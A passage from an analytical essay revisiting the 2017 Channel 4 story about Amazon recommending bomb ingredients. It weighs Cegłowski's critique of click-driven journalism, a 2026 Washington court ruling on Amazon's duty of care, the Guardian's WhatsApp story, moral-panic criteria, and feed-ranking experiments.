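Cegłowski also asked how much duty of care Amazon has when it recommends products. He meant the question to sound absurd, and used ammonia and bleach as his example. In February 2026, the Supreme Court of Washington, Amazon's home state, considered a serious version of the question.

The case concerns four people aged between 17 and 27 who died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying the same chemical from Amazon. Their families allege that Amazon's pages for the chemical also suggested products that would assist a suicide, under headings such as "Frequently bought together". They also allege that the chemical has no legitimate household use in the form sold, that bereaved parents had been warning Amazon about it since 2018, and that Amazon deleted customer reviews describing the deaths.

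Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the claims. An appeal court agreed, reasoning that under old precedents a suicide breaks the legal chain between a seller's conduct and the death. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Whitener (2026), in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc*, wrote that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm of selling the chemical, and that a jury should decide whether these deaths were foreseeable.

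Amazon had argued that the danger was obvious or known, and that sellers are not liable when someone misuses a product that has no defect. It also said there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling a product, so a retailer might be sued after hearing of a single case. The court replied that Amazon could still raise its defences later. At this stage the judges had to assume that the families' allegations were true, and they did not find that Amazon was liable or that its suggestions had caused a death.

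In a separate opinion, Justice González paid more attention to the recommender. "Algorithms are not neutral," he wrote, adding that Amazon had created its own to sell more products. He saw no difference between marketing these goods together online and placing them side by side on a shop shelf. He went further than the main opinion in thinking that a jury might find Amazon's conduct reckless or even intentional if the families could prove their case.

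The ruling concerns negligence, which does not require an intention to cause harm. Cegłowski had asked whether Amazon was trying to persuade its customers to poison people, and it plainly was not. A negligence claim can rest on what the company should have foreseen and whether it took reasonable care, which is why the alleged warnings matter so much in Whitener's opinion. Channel 4 had no comparable history of deaths to report, and the ingredients of black powder have ordinary uses. Even if the families won, that would not show that Amazon had been negligent in suggesting sulfur to someone buying potassium nitrate.

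The allegations, however, cast doubt on Cegłowski's confidence that harmful buyers are too few to influence the software. According to the complaints, two of the four people who died had bought one of the companion products as well as the chemical. If enough earlier customers had bought both for the same reason, their purchases could have produced the suggestions that later customers saw.

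## How the story spread, and Cegłowski's explanation

Within three days of Channel 4's story, versions of it had appeared in Britain, the United States and Australia. Most of the outlets that picked it up did not ask who was buying the goods. Cegłowski treated the errors in their coverage as evidence that the economics of online publishing were ruining journalism. Most of his criticisms are fair, but some reporters did confirm that the lists existed, though they did not examine the bomb-making interpretation.

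### What the copies changed

Cegłowski noted on Idle Words that The New York Times left out the shrapnel claim but wrongly described thermite as powders that explode. Slashdot's *Amazon 'Reviewing' Its Website After It Suggested Bomb-Making Items* (2017) reproduced the opening of the Times article, which attributed the findings to Channel 4 and blamed an "apparently faulty algorithm". But if customers were buying these products together, the algorithm was working as Amazon intended.

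Vice relied on the Times. In *Amazon Is Reviewing an Algorithm That Grouped Bomb Ingredients Together*, Schwartz called the ball bearings "DIY shrapnel" and said Amazon had paired them with the components of thermite. Channel 4 had said only that they appeared beside "some of these chemical components". Cegłowski also accused Vice of implying that thermite is an explosive. That is a little harsh, since Schwartz, like Channel 4, described thermite as used in incendiary bombs, but the article did offer it as an example of ingredients for a homemade bomb. According to Cegłowski, Slate repeated the shrapnel claim.

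The Independent's *Build your own bomb* was the most confused. It described what would happen if readers clicked on "Thermite", as though Amazon sold it ready-made, and it listed ball bearings, switches and cables as "specific chemicals". Cegłowski complained that the web address contained "mother of Satan", a nickname for TATP, presumably to attract searches. The article discussed TATP as the suspected explosive at Parsons Green, but that had nothing to do with the products on Amazon's lists.

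Articles that Cegłowski did not mention also had errors. Uproxx wrote that Channel 4 had put 45 kg of black powder in its basket, despite a law against buying more than 100 g at once. The basket held separate ingredients, and the limit Channel 4 described was on making the powder. The Reuters story in Fortune said the ingredients were legal to buy, but did not mention that one of them required a licence.

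Even the BBC, the one outlet Cegłowski praised, altered a detail. Channel 4 had referred to prosecutions of people who bought several chemicals along with electronic components, but the BBC reported arrests for buying large quantities of chemicals.

Other outlets also considered innocent explanations. Despite its alarming headline, TNW's *Amazon’s recommendation engine offers a shopping list for making bombs* (2017) suggested that the buyers might be welders or people who make fireworks and rockets. CBS New York's *Amazon Reviewing Website After Suggesting Bomb-Making Materials* (2017), written partly from Associated Press material, cited unnamed experts who pointed to amateur firework-makers and "backyard rocket scientists". It may have appeared after Cegłowski's essay.

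Some reporters repeated Channel 4's search. The New Daily's *Amazon reviews algorithm after recommending bomb ingredients to customers* (2017) confirmed the pairings in a search from Australia, and Schwartz wrote that the Times had reported similar suggestions in the United States. Business Insider's *Amazon's algorithm reportedly suggests shoppers purchase items* (2017) opened with the danger, although its reporter had found good evidence of harmless buyers. The reporter found that one thermite ingredient also led to supplies for magnetic slime, a craft project, and noted that school science clubs post videos of the thermite reaction.

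The writer who told Cegłowski about a short deadline also cited the Times as a reason not to correct the piece. Cegłowski is the only source for this exchange, but it is consistent with the Vice and Uproxx articles, which both cited the Times.

### Do clicks explain it?

Cegłowski traced these errors to an advertising market that Google and Facebook dominated and that made publishers chase clicks. He was right about that market in 2017. The research firm eMarketer estimated that the two companies took more than 60% of American spending on digital advertising that year. By 2022, it estimated, their share had fallen to just below half, partly because Amazon had become a large seller of advertising.

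Cegłowski's claim that going viral was "the only measure of success in publishing" was too strong even then. Subscriptions brought in about 60% of The New York Times Company's revenue in 2017, yet its reporters made the thermite error, and other writers relied on their article. Social media has since become a much weaker source of readers. The Reuters Institute, using figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, reported in January 2025 that traffic from Facebook to news sites had fallen by about two thirds in two years, and a year later that traffic from Google search had fallen by about a third. Publishers still depend on these companies but have less to gain from a story that spreads on Facebook.

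Studies of newsrooms support Cegłowski's claim that clicks put pressure on writers, but also show that editors can limit that pressure. For *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), the sociologist Caitlin Petre studied Chartbeat, the Times and Gawker Media, a group of blogs. Gawker displayed traffic rankings on office screens, and its writers found them hard to ignore. During her research, the Times largely kept such figures from its reporters, and its editors used them selectively.

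Angèle Christin, also a sociologist, compared a news site in New York with one in Paris in *Metrics at Work* (2020). Both used similar software to track readers and faced similar commercial pressure, but their staff responded differently. In New York, editors followed the numbers closely, while many staff writers kept their distance from them. In Paris, editors were more ambivalent about clicks, but writers worried about them more and saw them as a sign of whether their work mattered to the public. Neither study measured whether writers under more pressure make more factual errors, the step most important to Cegłowski's argument.

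Copying is also older than Facebook's power over publishers. In a study of British news from 2006, Cardiff University researchers found that about 60% of domestic news stories in the quality papers came wholly or mainly from news agencies or public relations material. Cegłowski partly conceded the point when he told Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, that reporters had been "busy, harried and on deadline since the first newspaper".

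In that interview, he compared online advertising to a casino and called tools that track popular stories its slot machines. He wanted publishers to judge reporters on their whole body of work, find ways for readers to pay directly, and employ an independent ombudsman to resist "herd behavior". He also thought workers at Google and Facebook could force changes but had declined to. His remedies are sensible whether or not clicks are the main cause, because writers have less reason to hurry when their newsroom stops scoring each article.

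### The first mistake was made for television

The biggest difficulty for this explanation is that the original report was a television investigation rather than a junior freelancer's morning rewrite. According to Uproxx, Channel 4's film lasted nine minutes. Its reporters filled a basket, got comments from Amazon and a senior politician, and asked experts to verify the chemicals.

Channel 4 is publicly owned but earns most of its money from advertising, chiefly on television, so it had a reason to want attention. Cegłowski wrote that presenting innocent purchases as a story about terrorism guaranteed as much attention as possible. His criticism is fair, but it would apply equally to a newspaper in the 1960s and has little to do with Google or Facebook.

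The reporters seem to have had too narrow an idea of what needed checking. Their experts confirmed what the chemicals were, but the published report includes nobody who could explain who normally buys them. More time would not have helped unless someone thought to ask who buys them. Cegłowski's account explains why the interpretation survived so many retellings much better than it explains why Channel 4 arrived at it.

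### The Guardian's WhatsApp story

Cegłowski's comparison case has the same weakness. On 13 January 2017 the Guardian reported that WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, had a "backdoor" that let outsiders read encrypted messages. The story was about messages still undelivered when the recipient changed phones. WhatsApp encrypted them again for the new phone and sent them without first asking the sender to confirm the change. In principle, the company or a government that could pressure it might exploit this to intercept those messages.

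WhatsApp's designers had chosen this so that people would not lose messages when they replaced a phone. The security specialist Bruce Schneier considered it a small vulnerability for anyone worried about such a government and "nothing to worry about" for everyone else (*WhatsApp Security Vulnerability*, 2017). He disclosed in the same piece that he had signed a letter of protest. In that letter, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the Guardian's article "reckless" and asked for a retraction and an apology, as reported in Threatpost's *Coalition of Cryptographers, Researchers Urge Guardian to Retract WhatsApp Story* (2017). The critics feared that activists would switch from WhatsApp to something less secure.

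Paul Chadwick, the Guardian's readers' editor, published his review on 28 June. He found that the paper had not tested the claim "with an appropriate range of experts", according to *Guardian Readers’ Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article* (Mayhew, 2017). iMediaEthics also quoted him as saying that the Guardian had reduced the cause for alarm without reducing its "expressions of alarm".

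The Guardian began to amend its article sooner than the six months Cegłowski gave. According to the correction note reproduced by iMediaEthics, the Guardian removed the word "backdoor" on the day of publication and added a summary of the experts' concerns 12 days later. The more important changes took more than five months. News Sniffer, which records edits to news articles, shows that the headline changed from a "vulnerability" that "allows snooping" to a "design feature". The word "backdoor" remained in the web address.

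The Guardian's WhatsApp story was an exclusive, so copying does not explain it either. Like Channel 4, the paper made a real technical observation but did not ask enough of the right people what it meant. But the case supports Cegłowski's belief in ombudsmen, because Chadwick could investigate his own paper and publish the result. As Cegłowski told Poynter, The New York Times had just abolished its equivalent post.

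### How long the story lasted

Cegłowski called stories "ineradicable" once rival outlets have copied them. Nine years later, the Amazon story still circulates without its rebuttal. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, lists two reports under *Incident 329*, from Channel 4 and Business Insider, but no response from a critic, although the site invites them. Software has classified the entry under a heading that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

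In July 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, cited the Channel 4 report in a brief supporting the families in the Washington case against Amazon. The *Electronic Privacy Information Center Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs-Petitioners* says the report was about recommended products "that combine to produce a bomb" and does not mention the criticism. The report was one of many examples in the brief, and the families' own allegations did not depend on it. EPIC was right that Amazon had displayed the groupings, but the suggestion that they amounted to a bomb kit has survived uncorrected.

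The rebuttal has lasted too, and it spread in much the same way. Techdirt's *British News Channel Touts Amazon Bomb Materials Moral Panic* and Boing Boing repeated it largely as Cegłowski wrote it, without reporting any checks. Boing Boing turned his statement that bombers do not favour black powder into the stronger claim that it is "not a useful bomb-making compound". In Daring Fireball's *The Real Story in This Mess* (2017), the technology writer John Gruber said that the suggestions had been helping people do high school chemistry experiments, and did not mention the black powder hobbyists. In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom's *De anatomie van een morele paniek* (2017) presented the hobbyists as the established cause.

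A Techdirt reader disputed the ball mill explanation, saying that serious hobbyists avoid grinding black powder with steel balls because they could cause sparks. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, and less careful buyers might use steel anyway, but a reporter could have asked a fireworks society about it. The writers who repeated Cegłowski's explanation had no editor demanding a rewrite of Channel 4's story. They seem to have trusted him because he was knowledgeable and his explanation made sense. People who copy the Times often do so for the same reason.

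### Was it a moral panic?

The episode meets some of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria. Volatility fits best, because the story broke on a Monday, Amazon announced its review that Wednesday, and the alarm soon faded. There was also concern in the press coverage, Yvette Cooper's reaction and the social media outrage that the BBC described, although none of this shows how worried the wider public was.

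It is doubtful that there was a consensus about the story. TNW and the BBC published innocent explanations while it was still new, and a Slashdot reader pointed out on 20 September that knowing what a bomber is likely to buy does little to show whether a typical buyer is a bomber. A Techdirt reader in England wrote, "I don't see any panic. Moral or otherwise."

Hostility, one feature of a moral panic, fits the Amazon story poorly because the story had no clear folk devil. In Reason's *Panic Attacks*, an article about the American anthrax scare of 2001, Goode described another feature, sensitisation, in which people exaggerate small threats until even imaginary ones seem dangerous. Sensitisation is easier to recognise in the Amazon story, which treated an ordinary bag of steel balls as shrapnel.

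Gizmodo's *Amazon’s helpful algorithm reveals that customers like to make explosives* shows how much context mattered. This undated Independence Day post, apparently from well before 2017, treated the thermite pairing as a joke, although it warned readers not to make thermite. Three days after the Parsons Green bombing, a similar list looked like evidence of terrorism.

Cegłowski's case rests mainly on the criterion of disproportionality, which fits the shrapnel claim and the hint that many customers were making bombs, but not every concern in the report. Hassan had bought ingredients from Amazon, and one of the chemicals that Channel 4 found required a licence. The episode was a brief media scare with several features of a moral panic, so the essay's title somewhat overstates it.

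### The danger Cegłowski preferred

Cegłowski wanted the public to worry less about bombs on Amazon and more about surveillance and manipulation by companies that sell advertising. He told Poynter that machine learning needs "truly enormous amounts of user data", which drives companies towards aggressive surveillance.

Amazon's surveillance is well documented. In its brief, EPIC describes how Amazon logs clicks, scrolling and the movement of a cursor over the "add to cart" button, and argues that the company uses this data to influence purchases. EPIC therefore repeats the bomb story while also making an argument very close to Cegłowski's. The two concerns overlap here, as they did in the case of the extremist books that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Amazon recommending.

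It is harder to show that the manipulation works. The most direct test of political advertising is *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. They studied about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the vote. This had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

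Other experiments from that election changed the feed itself. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking, to some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. After three months, those users had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. In a study of another 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the amount of content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They could rule out effects on attitudes larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a small change.

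Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with the researchers on all three studies. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been less harmful than usual. A few months is also a short time to change someone who has used Facebook for a decade. An experiment on individuals also cannot detect changes that affect everyone at once, such as politicians learning to write angrier posts.

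Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign, using a browser extension that did not need the company's cooperation. Showing people fewer posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

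Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative accounts they had found through the ranked feed. That could also help explain why the 2020 experiments, which changed the feeds of established users, found so little.

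A feed can therefore shift some political views, which makes Cegłowski's concern more credible than it looked after the 2020 studies. But the effects are modest, and because these two experiments tested the ranking of posts, they do not establish his claim that an advertiser can buy the same influence. His statement that the business "relies entirely" on psychological manipulation goes well beyond the evidence, since much online advertising shows a product to someone already looking for it.

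Cegłowski's complaint about "minimal ethical oversight" is now out of date in the European Union. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The act bans ads targeted at children through profiling, and ads targeted at anyone using profiles based on sensitive information such as religion or political opinions. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failings in its public ad archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

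Amazon's European store is subject to these rules, and in November 2025 an EU court rejected the company's attempt to avoid the stricter ones. The option without profiling would probably do little about a list like the one Channel 4 found, because such a list comes from other customers' purchases and a shopper who refuses profiling can still see it. The duty to assess risks is more relevant, though it does not name particular combinations of products. The act does not apply to Amazon's British store, because Britain has left the EU.
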